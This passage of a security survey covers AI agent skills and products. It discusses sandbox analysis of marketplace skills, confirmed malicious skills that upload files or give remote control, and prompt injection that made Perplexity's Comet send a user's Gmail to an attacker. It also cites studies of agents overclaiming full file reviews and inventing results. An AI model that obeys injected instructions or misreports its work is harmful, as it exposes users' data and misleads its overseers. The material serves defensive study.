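Enforcement explains why developers erred mainly by declaring too many permissions. If a developer forgot a permission, the function that needed it failed, probably during testing, whereas an extra permission caused no visible problem. In the notation used earlier, Android ensured that A ⊆ D for the resources that permissions protected, so a reader could treat the list as an upper limit on what the app could reach. Pandey and colleagues describe the same pattern in browser extensions, where the browser enforces permissions and developers also ask for more than they need.

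A skill works just as well when its author leaves a tool off the list, so nothing prompts the author to correct the omission. The skill may be able to do more or less than the list suggests.

A declaration could limit what a skill does if software enforced it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a sandbox that would do this. A skill's developer declares a set of capabilities, each pairing a type of resource with a level of access. A program checks the set against the skill's files before installation, and the sandbox then checks every action and blocks any that go beyond the set. A skill that declared only file reading could not send the files it read to anyone, even if an attacker took control of it.

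Enforcement would probably bring back the Android problem, because authors would have a reason to request extra access to keep their skills from failing. That would still be an improvement for someone assessing an attack surface, since under-declaration is usually worse than over-declaration.

### What one run can miss

The sandbox logs often differed from what the files suggested.

| Activity | Listings whose files showed the capability | Listings whose run recorded the activity |
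|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | About 50% | 518 (8%) |
| Writing files | 31% | 2,571 (41%) |
| Network requests | 31% | 286 (5%) |
| Reading credentials | 13% | 344 (5%) |

Except for file writing, the runs recorded much less than the files would allow. One reason is that a single run follows only one path through a skill. If a skill can create, share and delete calendar events, an agent that creates one event never reaches the code for deleting them. Some code runs only on a certain date, on a certain kind of machine or after a particular request. The sandbox also had no open connection to the internet, so a skill that depended on an online service may have stopped early. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably have got further.

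For these reasons, Pandey and colleagues treat the recorded activity as a lower bound on capability.

One family of skills contained a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. No other file in the skill mentions the script, so the agent had no reason to run it and no sandbox run triggered it. A user could still run it directly, or an attacker could persuade the agent to run it. Someone reading the folder could have found the script, but the company's automated reading had no rule for such scripts, and the researchers discovered the family only during a separate check for missed cases. They don't report how many skills it includes.

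The two methods also often flagged different listings.

| Flagged by | Listings with a risk finding | Listings with a threat score above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 978 | 11 |
| Reading only | 1,653 | 292 |
| Running only | 708 | 33 |
| Either method | 3,339 | 336 |

Running the skills flagged 37% of the listings that reading had flagged for risk and 19% of those that reading had passed. A listing flagged by one method is therefore more likely to be flagged by the other, but one that passes the reading can still be flagged when run.

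Much of the disagreement comes from the different evidence each method has. Reading flagged 703 listings for relying on outside software that nobody had vetted, while running flagged one. A file can show the name of an outside package, but a log rarely shows whether anyone has vetted it. Running flagged more listings where a compromise could spread beyond the skill itself, 730 compared with 526 for reading.

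Neither method can detect changes that other people later make to the software a skill depends on. Of the 2,871 listings with such dependencies, 2,830 (99%) had at least one without a fixed version number. A skill could pass both tests and then download different code the next day, even if its author had changed nothing.

Reading a skill's files also has limits. *SkillSentry* (2026) notes that the advertised task may require an operation that looks suspicious, and that the file alone doesn't show whether the agent will ever reach that operation. *AgentTrap* (2026) adds that reading can't establish how a particular model, in a particular setting, will respond to a malicious skill. The agent may also run commands that the skill doesn't list. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), Taneja and Weber, whose company makes a permission gate for agents, recorded 144 commands that an agent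 ran while following 39 skills. Two matched the documentation word for word, and 34.7% were of a kind that the skills' code blocks never showed.

### Whose actions the sandbox records

A sandbox records everything the test agent does, including things it would have done without the skill. For example, the agent may routinely check which programs are installed, write a file of notes or look up an environment variable. The presence of one of these actions in the log doesn't prove that the skill caused it.

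The usual solution is a control run, with the same agent in the same sandbox but without the skill. Most of the 6,309 listings had no control run. In a smaller group that had them, every control run included shell use and environment reads, so seeing either in a skill's run was no evidence about the skill.

The figure of one in twelve is hard to interpret. Shell use and environment reads each appear for exactly 518 listings, the same number that Claude Sonnet 4.6 read. Pandey and colleagues don't explain the match. These may be the same listings, and they may also be the group with control runs. If so, the figure reflects which listings had a certain kind of test, not how many skills used a shell.

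Other records from the same runs suggest that commands were more common than one in twelve. Programs that run code, such as the Python interpreter, appeared in 1,448 listings, and package managers and installers appeared in 1,105. Something must have started those programs, though again the agent may have done so on its own initiative.

Instead of doing control runs, the researchers filtered out any tool or process that appeared in at least half of all listings, along with four programs that belong to the test agent. This filter wrongly removes something that many skills really do, and wrongly keeps a habit that the agent shows in 40% of runs. File writing appeared in 41% of the listings, below the cutoff, although only 31% of the skills seemed able to write files, judging from the skills' own files. The difference may come from the agent saving its own work, or from the model that read the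 files missing some cases.

The same doubt applies to the 708 listings that only the runs flagged for risk. The judge model based each finding on that listing's own log, so each finding refers to something that happened. But the judge couldn't distinguish what the skill caused from what the agent would have done anyway.

The agent's own account of its actions is even weaker evidence. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a sandbox that keeps the agent's statements separate from records of system calls, network traffic and file changes. An agent's report that it refused to send a password doesn't show that the skill would have sent it. The test agent also chooses which of the permitted actions to try, so a cautious agent can make a dangerous skill look harmless.

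A better design isolates the effect of the skill. SkillScope did this by running each skill twice, once with a doubtful action and once without it. *SkillSentry* likewise bases its verdict on whether the skill caused the observed effect and whether that effect goes beyond the skill's advertised function. Both designs require more runs, which becomes expensive for thousands of skills. They also work best when the researcher already suspects a particular action.

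### A sandbox search for malicious skills

Running a skill gives the most convincing evidence when it catches an attack in progress. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills this way in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, starting from 98,380 in skillsmp and another community registry.

1. In January 2026 they searched the skills' scripts and instructions for 14 patterns that appear in known attacks, such as code that reads access keys. GPT-5.2 helped to judge the written instructions. The search selected 4,287 skills (4.4%).
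2. They ran each of these skills in an isolated container with fake keys and passwords, using three to five different inputs and a limit of 60 seconds. The runs set off at least one alarm for 762 skills, for example by sending a fake key to an outside address.
3. Two researchers reviewed the logs and code of those 762 skills. They counted a skill as malicious only if both considered this at least probable.

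The registries later removed all 157 skills. One was a calculator whose script gave a remote attacker control of the computer. Another was a copy of an ordinary presentation skill with three added lines that caused the agent to upload the user's files.

In 115 of the 157 skills (73%), the reviewers found behavior that nobody could have inferred from the public documentation, most often a connection to an undocumented address. In the other 42, a careful reader of the documentation could in principle have seen the harmful capability. These shares depend heavily on a single publisher, which imitated well-known brands and produced 85 of the skills from one template.

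The 94,093 skills that matched none of the preselection patterns did not go through the sandbox stage, so the study would have missed any attack that didn't resemble the known ones. Liu and colleagues did examine and run 150 of these skills, but only to build a set of benign examples for testing their method. They replaced 12 candidates because the two reviewers disagreed about them. That is reasonable for a clean test set, but it removes the doubtful cases needed to estimate how many attacks were missed.

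The short runs leave even more uncertainty about the selected skills. Liu and colleagues reviewed a sample of 413 of the 4,130 they had not confirmed as malicious, and judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers, such as code that waits for a certain date or for a company's live server. At that rate, about 3,850 of the 4,130 would contain them. Nobody has seen these skills do anything malicious, and the reviewers had to judge them by reading, which the researchers themselves think can't separate malice from ordinary functions. The number of malicious skills among the 4,287 could therefore be anywhere from 157 to about 4,000. The confirmed share of 0.16% of all the skills is only a minimum for how common malicious skills are.

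Pandey and colleagues judged a far larger share of listings, 5.4%, suspicious or malicious because they required less evidence, only a high enough score from the automated scan. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were hacking tools that their authors had openly published as such, which some marketplaces might allow.

Selecting only skills that show signs of malice also leaves out most skills with a large attack surface. Of the 6,309 listings in the collection, 1,621 reached the top two levels of exposure, and 1,306 of those (81%) had a benign verdict. A benign skill that reads customer records and sends email might match none of Liu and colleagues' patterns, yet an outside attacker could misuse it. Pandey and colleagues could count such skills because they ran listings without first checking them for threats.

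### When separate capabilities become dangerous together

Some capabilities are dangerous mainly in combination, so counting them is a poor measure of danger. Pandey and colleagues found that 628 listings (10%) had all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A skill that reads a user's notes, summarizes web pages and posts the result in a chat would have all three.

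The figure of 628 comes from reading the files. It counts routes through which data could leak, but the researchers did not observe any leaks. They also found 397 listings with access to both credentials and the network. They suggest that marketplaces review such combinations by hand before publication, since there are few enough to check and the reason for concern is specific. That would be more useful than ranking skills by how many capabilities they have, because a skill with five minor capabilities may be safer than one with three that are dangerous together.

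These counts could greatly understate the number of agents with all three parts, because the rest of the session may supply the parts a skill lacks. If an agent can already browse the web and send email, a skill that only reads private notes completes the trifecta, although nobody would flag that skill by itself.

Skills that are harmless alone can do harm together, as Zhu, Lyu and colleagues showed in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026).

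*Runaway Reaction* (2026) gives a formal reason why checking skills one at a time isn't enough. It defines a skill's capability space as all sequences of one or more of its capabilities, without repeats. With m capabilities, the number of sequences is the sum of m!/(m − k)! for k from 1 to m. Two capabilities allow 4 sequences (each one alone, and the two in either order), and four allow 64. If two skills have two capabilities each, with no overlap, separate reviews cover 8 sequences, but an agent with both skills can carry out 64, including 56 that neither skill allows alone.

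If all 64 sequences are safe, each skill must be safe alone, because its sequences are among the 64. But skills that are each safe alone may not be safe together. Reading a password may be safe when nothing leaves the computer, and sending a message may be safe when it contains nothing private, but reading a password and then sending a message may not be. Most of the 56 new sequences will be harmless, so the formula measures how much the separate reviews leave unchecked, not how much of that is dangerous.

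Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, searched 1,520 ClawHub skills for eight capabilities and listed ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Individually, 651 of the skills had no forbidden combination. Those 651 form 211,575 possible pairs, and in 47,075 of these (22.25%) the two skills together had at least one.

The researchers estimated that 18.2% of these alarms represented a real risk, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. They drew a sample of 200 cases, each consisting of a pair and one forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each case, and a person who could see their answers made the final decision. The researchers then weighted the sample to match the full set. Many of the errors probably arose because the search for capabilities matched fixed patterns in code and prose, so mentioning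 a capability could count as having it.

With a further assumption about pairs that set off several alarms, they estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky. Even at that low rate, a user who picked ten of the 651 skills at random would have about two risky pairs on average, because ten skills form 45 pairs. Real users don't choose at random, so people who install skills for related tasks could have more or fewer.

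The same 18.2% is a reason to be cautious about the 628 listings with the lethal trifecta. Pandey and colleagues used a model to read whole files, which should work better than matching patterns, but they don't report how many of the 628 are confirmed when a person checks them.

Whether an agent uses a dangerous combination of skills also depends on its model. Wang, Qian and colleagues gave models skills that together let them download and run a program, then directly asked them to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the download in all 39 trials and ran the program in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the researchers changed only the installed skills, compliance was highest with no skills at all, at 17 of 18 trials, so the skills had not persuaded the models to comply. A review of the skills' files could have identified the dangerous combination,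 but not which of the three models would act on it.

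## What makers of agent products publish

Outsiders can read the files of a skill and the code of most MCP servers, but the makers of finished agent products usually keep their code private. A buyer has to rely largely on what the maker publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected the public information on 30 widely used agents, 23 of them fully closed source. The researchers could usually find what kinds of action a product takes, but they found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety items they looked for.

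### How the researchers compiled the Index

The researchers started with 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls without help, handle general tasks and work without programming. It also needed either wide public interest or a prominent developer, such as one valued at $1 billion or more. The final 30 are 12 chat applications with tools (such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code), 5 browser agents, and 13 platforms where businesses build their own agents (such as Microsoft Copilot Studio).

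Each agent's entry has 45 fields, from its price to how a user can stop it. Seven authors filled these in from documentation, websites, demonstrations, papers and policies available by December 31, 2025, and a second person reviewed every entry. They opened accounts where they could and looked at the interfaces, but did not test how the agents behaved. The companies had four weeks to correct the drafts. About 23% replied, and only 4 of 30 made substantive comments.

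The Index marks a field "None found" when the researchers found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that the thing doesn't exist. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). The eight safety fields were blank 56% of the time, compared with 8% for the other fields. Business platforms had the most gaps in the safety fields (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

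The exact counts are uncertain. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 announcement of the Index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gave 198 blank fields instead of 227 and ranked browser agents as the worst documented. One of the eight safety fields also covers known incidents, where a blank may mean that there are none. Even without that field, more than half of the safety information is missing.

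### Which parts of the attack surface a reader could reconstruct

| Part of the attack surface | What the Index recorded | What a reader still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The main types of action, such as clicking and typing in a browser or editing files and running commands; MCP support in 20 of 30 agents | Which tools a particular user or company has added |
| Accounts and credentials | No field devoted to them | Almost everything, since they depend on the installation |
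| Approval | Confirmation before file edits and commands in 3 command-line agents, and before steps such as logins and payments in 4 browser agents | Whether the user has turned it off |
| Isolation | A sandbox or virtual machine for 9 agents | Whether the other 21 have any |
| Defenses against prompt injection | Some defense for 7 agents | How well it works |
| Monitoring | Detailed records of actions for 10 agents, summarized reasoning for 6 | Whether many of the business platforms record individual runs |

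Tools are the best documented part of an agent product, but even an accurate list can go out of date as soon as a user connects an MCP server. On the business platforms, the customer chooses the tools. The researchers described the most capable agent a customer could readily build, so an entry may greatly overstate what a particular company's agent can do.

Approval requirements are similarly hard to determine from the documentation, because it gives the range of possible settings, while an attacker faces the one the user picked. Claude Code asks before it runs commands, edits files or reads outside its starting folder, but it can take many steps without asking if the user switches on automatic approval. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but those that start automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run without it.

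Safeguards on the business platforms are often optional too. Seven of the 13 describe guardrails that customers can set up but don't mention any sandboxing. For example, AI Agent Index's *Glean Agents* entry notes that customers can add protection against prompt injection. A reader can't tell from the entry whether a given company has done so.

Test results would help a reader judge these defenses, but 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Staufer and colleagues list four as having a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The true number may be lower, because Claude Code's entry refers to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model, and the case study of ChatGPT Agent gives a total of only two dedicated agent cards. A model's card can't cover the tools, memory and permissions that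 a product adds to the model.

### Reconstructing Comet's attack surface

Perplexity's Comet, one of the paper's three case studies, is a web browser with an assistant that can act on pages for the user. A reader can infer from the type of product alone that Comet has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The assistant reads pages that strangers write, so anyone with a website can try to give it instructions. It works in a browser where the user may be signed in to email, which gives it access to private data, and it can send that data out by visiting a web address.

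The specific tools are harder to work out. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry lists only "Actions in the browser" in its field for actions. Other fields note that Comet supports MCP and has a memory, but give few details of how the memory works. Perplexity commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to audit Comet, and the firm's account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), describes tools for fetching web pages, controlling the browser and searching the browsing history. Someone with only the Index entry might not think of the browsing history as something an attacker could steal.

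The entry mentions a more powerful capability only under known incidents. In November 2025, the browser security company SquareX reported that a thinly documented MCP interface let Comet's built-in extensions run commands on the user's computer. An attacker would first have to take over one of those extensions or Perplexity's website. SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* reports that Perplexity called this "fake security research" and said that users must agree to install local MCP tools and confirm each command. SquareX replied that its researchers had never seen a request for permission. The companies disagreed about consent and how realistic the attack was, but Perplexity's account also implies that Comet could run local commands, which a reader would not guess from "Actions in the browser".

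Readers have to look outside the Index to find out what Comet is authorized to do. PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that users must let Perplexity view their screens, send emails, access contacts and change calendar events before they can use the assistant's advanced features. These permissions give a much clearer idea of what a successful injection could do.

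Public information conflicts on whether Comet asks for approval. The Index entry marks the field "Not applicable", and the annotators note that they hadn't seen Comet ask. But LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* reports that on November 14, about seven weeks before the Index's cutoff, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, listed asking for permission among Comet's recent improvements. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* adds that the assistant pauses before logging in to accounts or making purchases. The annotators may have missed the change or tried an earlier version. A cautious reader would assume that Comet might follow an injected instruction without asking for approval.

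Three of Comet's safety fields, on sandboxing, internal test results and third-party testing, were marked "None found". The third-party testing entry was misleading, because Trail of Bits had tested Comet in April 2025, before its release that July, but did not publish its account until February 2026. The testers showed that a malicious web page could make the assistant send the user's Gmail messages to an attacker. Perplexity's security lead said the work helped the company close these gaps before launch, but Brave, which makes a competing browser, also found a prompt injection weakness in Comet in 2025.

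A reader therefore needed no technical documentation to draw the most important inference, that a hostile page could make the assistant act against its user. The documents were much less useful for working out how far an attack could spread beyond the browser or what would stop it.

### Missing statements and untested statements

The audit of Comet shows that a company can test a product without telling the public. A blank field could also mean that the safeguard doesn't exist, that the company keeps it confidential, or that the annotators, who searched mainly in English and Mandarin, missed the right page. Only one of the five agents from Chinese companies had a published safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues caution that the others may follow standards without saying so publicly.

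Missing test results may be weak evidence of a problem. A company with a good result has a commercial reason to publish it, so a buyer should be somewhat more suspicious if results have been missing for a long time. Asking the company directly is better than guessing why they are missing.

A completed field can be as hard to interpret as an empty one. HubSpot reports that the security firm PacketLabs performed a penetration test (an authorized attempt to break in) on Breeze, but it does not give the method or the results. The Index's annotators recorded such statements without checking them, so an agent with eight completed safety fields is better documented than an agent with one, but not necessarily safer.

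Perhaps no one can publish a complete account of an agent on the business platforms. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use Breeze, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model.

### Whether disclosure has improved

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 systems as of the end of 2024. It found a published safety policy for 19.4% of them, internal safety evaluations for 7.5% and external ones for 9%. In the second edition, half of the agents had a safety framework and 5 of 30 (17%) had published internal results.

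Most of that apparent progress could come from the choice of agents. Academic groups had built 18 of the original 67 systems. The second edition concentrated on major commercial products, whose makers are more likely to have formal safety policies. Only 9 of the 45 fields carried over unchanged. Developers' response rate fell from 36% to 23%, which Staufer and colleagues also attribute to the loss of the academic groups, which had replied more often.

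Some companies have published more since the second edition's cutoff. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from 2026, covers permissions, isolation and injection tests for three products, and reports several containment failures. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder but blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user selects, but MCP servers installed on the user's computer run outside it. A buyer who had read only that Cowork "runs in a virtual machine" would underestimate what an attacker could reach through those servers.

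The injection success rate a company reports also depends on how many attempts the test allows. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt to the responses. The 100-attempt figure is more relevant to an agent that reads email from strangers all day. Both figures come from testing the model on a benchmark, so neither measures how often attacks would succeed against Cowork with a particular user's accounts connected.

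Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous actions users approved. But a buyer should not treat "requires user approval" in a product's documentation as equivalent to a technical block.

These disclosures are an improvement for the products concerned, but they don't establish a trend across the industry. That would require someone to fill in the same fields again for a comparable set of agents. The disclosures also haven't met the demand for information. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners published in October, 47.7% of survey respondents wanted more transparency about what their agents do, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. In the study's interviews,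 six people did not consider agents transparent, four did, and three gave a qualified answer. One interviewee wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. Some had seen an agent stay within its permissions and still do more than they expected.

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a standard inventory that would fill many of the gaps in product documentation. The inventory would list an agent's tools, memory, credentials, approval steps, logs and links to other agents, so reviewers could compare versions. Companies would not have to publish their prompts or confidential documents, which removes one reason to withhold the information. The inventory would be most useful if each organization completed it for its own installation.

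## Asking an agent what it can do

A buyer who finds little in the documentation can ask the agent directly. Michael Samson's *Interrogators* (SANS Institute, 2025) found that a small banking agent usually listed its tools correctly. But an agent's information about its tools comes mainly from their descriptions, so even if it lists every tool, it will leave out whatever the descriptions omit. Agents are also much less reliable at predicting how well they will do a task, or reporting what they have just done, than at listing their tools.

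### How well an agent lists its tools

Samson's program, Agent Interrogator, sends questions to an agent through the agent's ordinary chat interface, without access to its code. A language model (GPT-4.1 in the tests) analyzes the answers. The first questions are about what the agent can do in broad terms, such as searching the web. Later questions are about which tools provide each capability and what inputs they take.

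Samson tried the program on three versions of the Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent, an open-source banking assistant with deliberate security flaws.

| Version of the agent | What the program found in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Two banking functions | Each function in 19 runs, and neither in the other run |
| The same agent with Gmail tools from an MCP server | The first nine functions in all 20 runs, and three later ones in 15, 11 and 9 runs |
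| No tools | No invented tools in any run |

Samson attributes the run that missed both banking functions to a temporary error. On the larger agent, the program most often missed tools that came up late in the questioning. It found the tool for replying to an email, which an attacker could use to get data out, in only 9 runs (45%).

The agent with no tools never claimed to have any in 20 runs, but it could still invent tools in up to about 14% of runs. This control also doesn't test whether an agent with real tools would exaggerate them. In 3 of 20 runs, the program listed a garbled entry, "checkGetUserTransactions", which a reader could have mistaken for an extra tool. According to the project page for *Agent Interrogator*, the current version merges duplicate entries.

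### Why one run is not enough

The program asks its questions in cycles, which Samson capped at five. A low cap saves money, but the program stops at the cap even if the agent has more tools to list. Samson blames the cap for the missed Gmail tools. The sample code on the project page uses the same cap, so a tester who copies it could also miss tools when testing a large agent.

Running the program several times and combining the lists also helps. If each run finds a tool with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the email-reply tool, the chance of missing it in all five runs is 0.55⁵, or about 5%.

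The runs may not be independent, however. They use the same program, cap and agent, so if the agent tends to list the reply tool last, the program may run out of cycles each time. Runs on the same day can also share a fault, such as a disconnected server. The 45% is also uncertain because it comes from only 20 runs. Its 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 68%, which puts the chance of five misses between 0.3% and 27%.

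Asking repeatedly won't reveal a tool that the agent never mentions. A server may offer some tools only to administrators, or the operator may have told the agent not to discuss certain tools. Agent Interrogator also doesn't question other agents that its target can call, so it may list a helper agent but none of the helper's tools.

A deliberately vulnerable test agent may reveal more when asked than a commercial one would. But *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 commercial models and found that outsiders can often recover their hidden instructions. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that recovery is harder when the instructions are long and structured. The instructions may include the tool definitions, but even a perfect copy of a definition only shows how the tool is described.

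### Why a complete answer inherits omissions

The banking agent's prompts didn't document the Gmail tools, so its description of them probably came from the MCP server's definitions. In that case, the agent was repeating text that anyone with access to the server could have requested directly.

A list of tool names obtained this way can be complete, because the model needs a tool's definition to call it. What each tool does is a different matter. Suppose an agent draws only on the descriptions and adds nothing of its own. The share of its real capabilities that it reports is then the product of two numbers:

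recall of the answer = share of the correctly described capabilities that the agent mentions × recall of the descriptions

If the descriptions cover half of what the tools can do and the agent mentions 90% of that, its answer covers 45%. Better questions can raise the 90%, but the answer can't cover more than half. The SANS test measured how many tools the agent named, not whether what it said about them matched their code.

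The code for Shi and colleagues' weather tool, for example, also reports each query to an analytics service, but nothing about this appears in the model's context. If a user asks whether the tool shares searches with anyone, a careful agent would answer that it doesn't know, and a careless one would answer no. Asking again would not reveal the analytics service.

An agent can also repeat false reassurances from its tool descriptions. The order tool for the MAX exchange is falsely described as requiring approval for every trade, and an agent with that tool would probably repeat this to its user.

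With skills, the answer also depends on when the user asks. Until the agent has read the body of SKILL.md, it can't report a step that appears only there. The answer should be better if the user asks the agent to read the whole folder first. But the agent is then auditing the skill, and models given a skill's files still miss many mismatches.

### When the model lacks facts about its setup

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested how an agent's claims change with what its developer tells it. They studied requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning," which an agent can fulfill only if something starts it again the next day. Developers usually give the model its tool definitions but rarely tell it whether it will run again after the conversation.

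The researchers sent 293 such requests to agents in several setups. They counted a response as a failure if it promised something impossible, falsely reported an action as done, or promised something possible without calling the necessary tool. When the agent had no tools and no information about its setup, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The automatic checker tended to flag too many failures, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it graded its own answers.

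When the agent couldn't fulfill any of the requests, adding a few plain facts to its description, such as "You run only when the user sends a message", nearly halved the open-weight models' failures, even though the agent's abilities hadn't changed. The remaining failures show that models don't always use the facts they have. Adding the facts made no difference when the agent had a scheduling tool.

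These results seem to conflict with the SANS control, in which an agent without tools never invented any. But the models and the questions both differed. Samson's program asked the agent about its capabilities, while Tang and colleagues asked for a favor. An agent might correctly answer that it has no reminder tool and still promise a reminder when a user asks for one. A tester should therefore try ordinary requests as well as direct questions.

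Agents also deny having tools they do have. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose agent claimed that it couldn't email anyone, although it had a Gmail connector. The researchers used a language model to find 6,623 accounts of agent failures in Reddit posts, and 204 of these (3.1%) involved an agent misstating its tools or capabilities. People choose what to post, so the percentage doesn't measure how often agents do this.

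In a separate survey, 73 experienced users considered this among the least serious failures, with an estimated severity of 1.83 out of 5. That makes sense for a user who just wants an email sent, but anyone assessing the agent's attack surface would miss a route that an attacker could use if they relied on the denial.

### What an agent can learn by trying a tool

An agent that can call a tool and observe the results doesn't have to rely on the tool's description. *OpaqueToolsBench* tests this approach with poorly documented tools for general function calling, chess and search. It also introduces ToolObserver, a system that revises a tool's documentation after observing the results of calls. ToolObserver outperformed existing methods of documenting tools automatically, which were expensive and unreliable on poorly documented tools.

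Calling a tool can reveal where its description is wrong about what it returns to the model. An agent that called the echo tool described earlier would see the secret key in the reply. But the weather tool returns only the weather, so repeated calls would look the same whether or not the server also reported each one to the analytics service. To detect that reporting, the agent would need evidence beyond the output, such as the tool's source code or a record of network traffic.

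Some facts are also too risky to learn by experiment. An agent could place an order to find out whether the order tool has an approval step, but if it has none, the agent will have made a trade.

Even visible results can mislead an agent. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) reports on four models whose tools failed silently, for example by returning an empty result with a success status code. In 56.6% of valid responses, the agent treated the empty data as real and gave the user invented results. An agent that makes this mistake while testing a broken tool could conclude that it works.

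### Predicting success before starting a task

A tool definition lists a capability but not how often it works. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) points out that a reliable agent and one that overclaims can therefore publish the same advertisement. Asking each agent how likely it is to succeed is not a reliable way to tell them apart, because models consistently overestimate their chances.

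Two studies asked models to estimate the probability of success before any work began. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro and let a second copy of each model read the code before estimating. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used two sets of command-line tasks and gave the models only the task description.

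| Tasks | Model | Actual success rate | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 35 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 points |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 15 points |
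| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 32% | 24 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2's smaller errors don't prove that it estimates its own abilities much better. A model that succeeds 73% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 27 points, whereas one that succeeds 22% of the time can overestimate by 78. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 99% on average, which put it close to that 78-point limit. But GLM-5.2 overestimated by less than its own limit. All three models also lowered their predictions on the harder command-line tasks, though not by enough.

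An overconfident model's estimates could still be useful if they were higher for the tasks it could do. When Kaddour and colleagues compared tasks a model solved with tasks it failed, the three models gave the solved task the higher estimate between 53% and 64% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. On one of Suvarna and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but Qwen failed all 32 attempts and GLM succeeded in 26.

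Some models get better at choosing tasks with experience. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them, and let it see its earlier results. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more selective and earned more. But even after several failures, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

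Models can remain overconfident after starting a task. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence halfway through long tasks was 77%, while the success rate was 31%. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) covers eight models controlling embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. The models generally expected near-complete success before starting, and their assessments afterward were more accurate but still too high.

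For someone estimating what an attacker could do with an agent, overconfidence is often a safer error than underconfidence, because it leads them to expect more capability than the agent shows. An overconfident prediction may also be close to what the agent can do over many attempts. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on the TBLite tasks averaged about 80%, nearly twice its success rate on a single attempt, but it solved 85% of the tasks at least once in 32 tries. Overconfidence would be dangerous if it extended to an agent's resistance to injected instructions, which the models in these studies weren't asked to predict.

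### Reporting past actions and permissions

An agent has better evidence about what it has done, because its tool calls and their results are usually in its context. Its reports are still often misleading. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. The files fit within each model's context window, and a file counted as covered if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent.

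The agents failed to cover at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% produced a report that explicitly claimed a full review and 27.5% produced one that didn't disclose the gap, so 80.4% of the reports were misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file.

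An agent's report can also be accurate but leave out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their logs in 5,115 real coding sessions and found that the messages referred to about one action in eleven. This isn't evidence of dishonesty, since a summary has to leave things out and few users want to read about every file search. But a user who relies on the summary won't know about most of the access the agent used.

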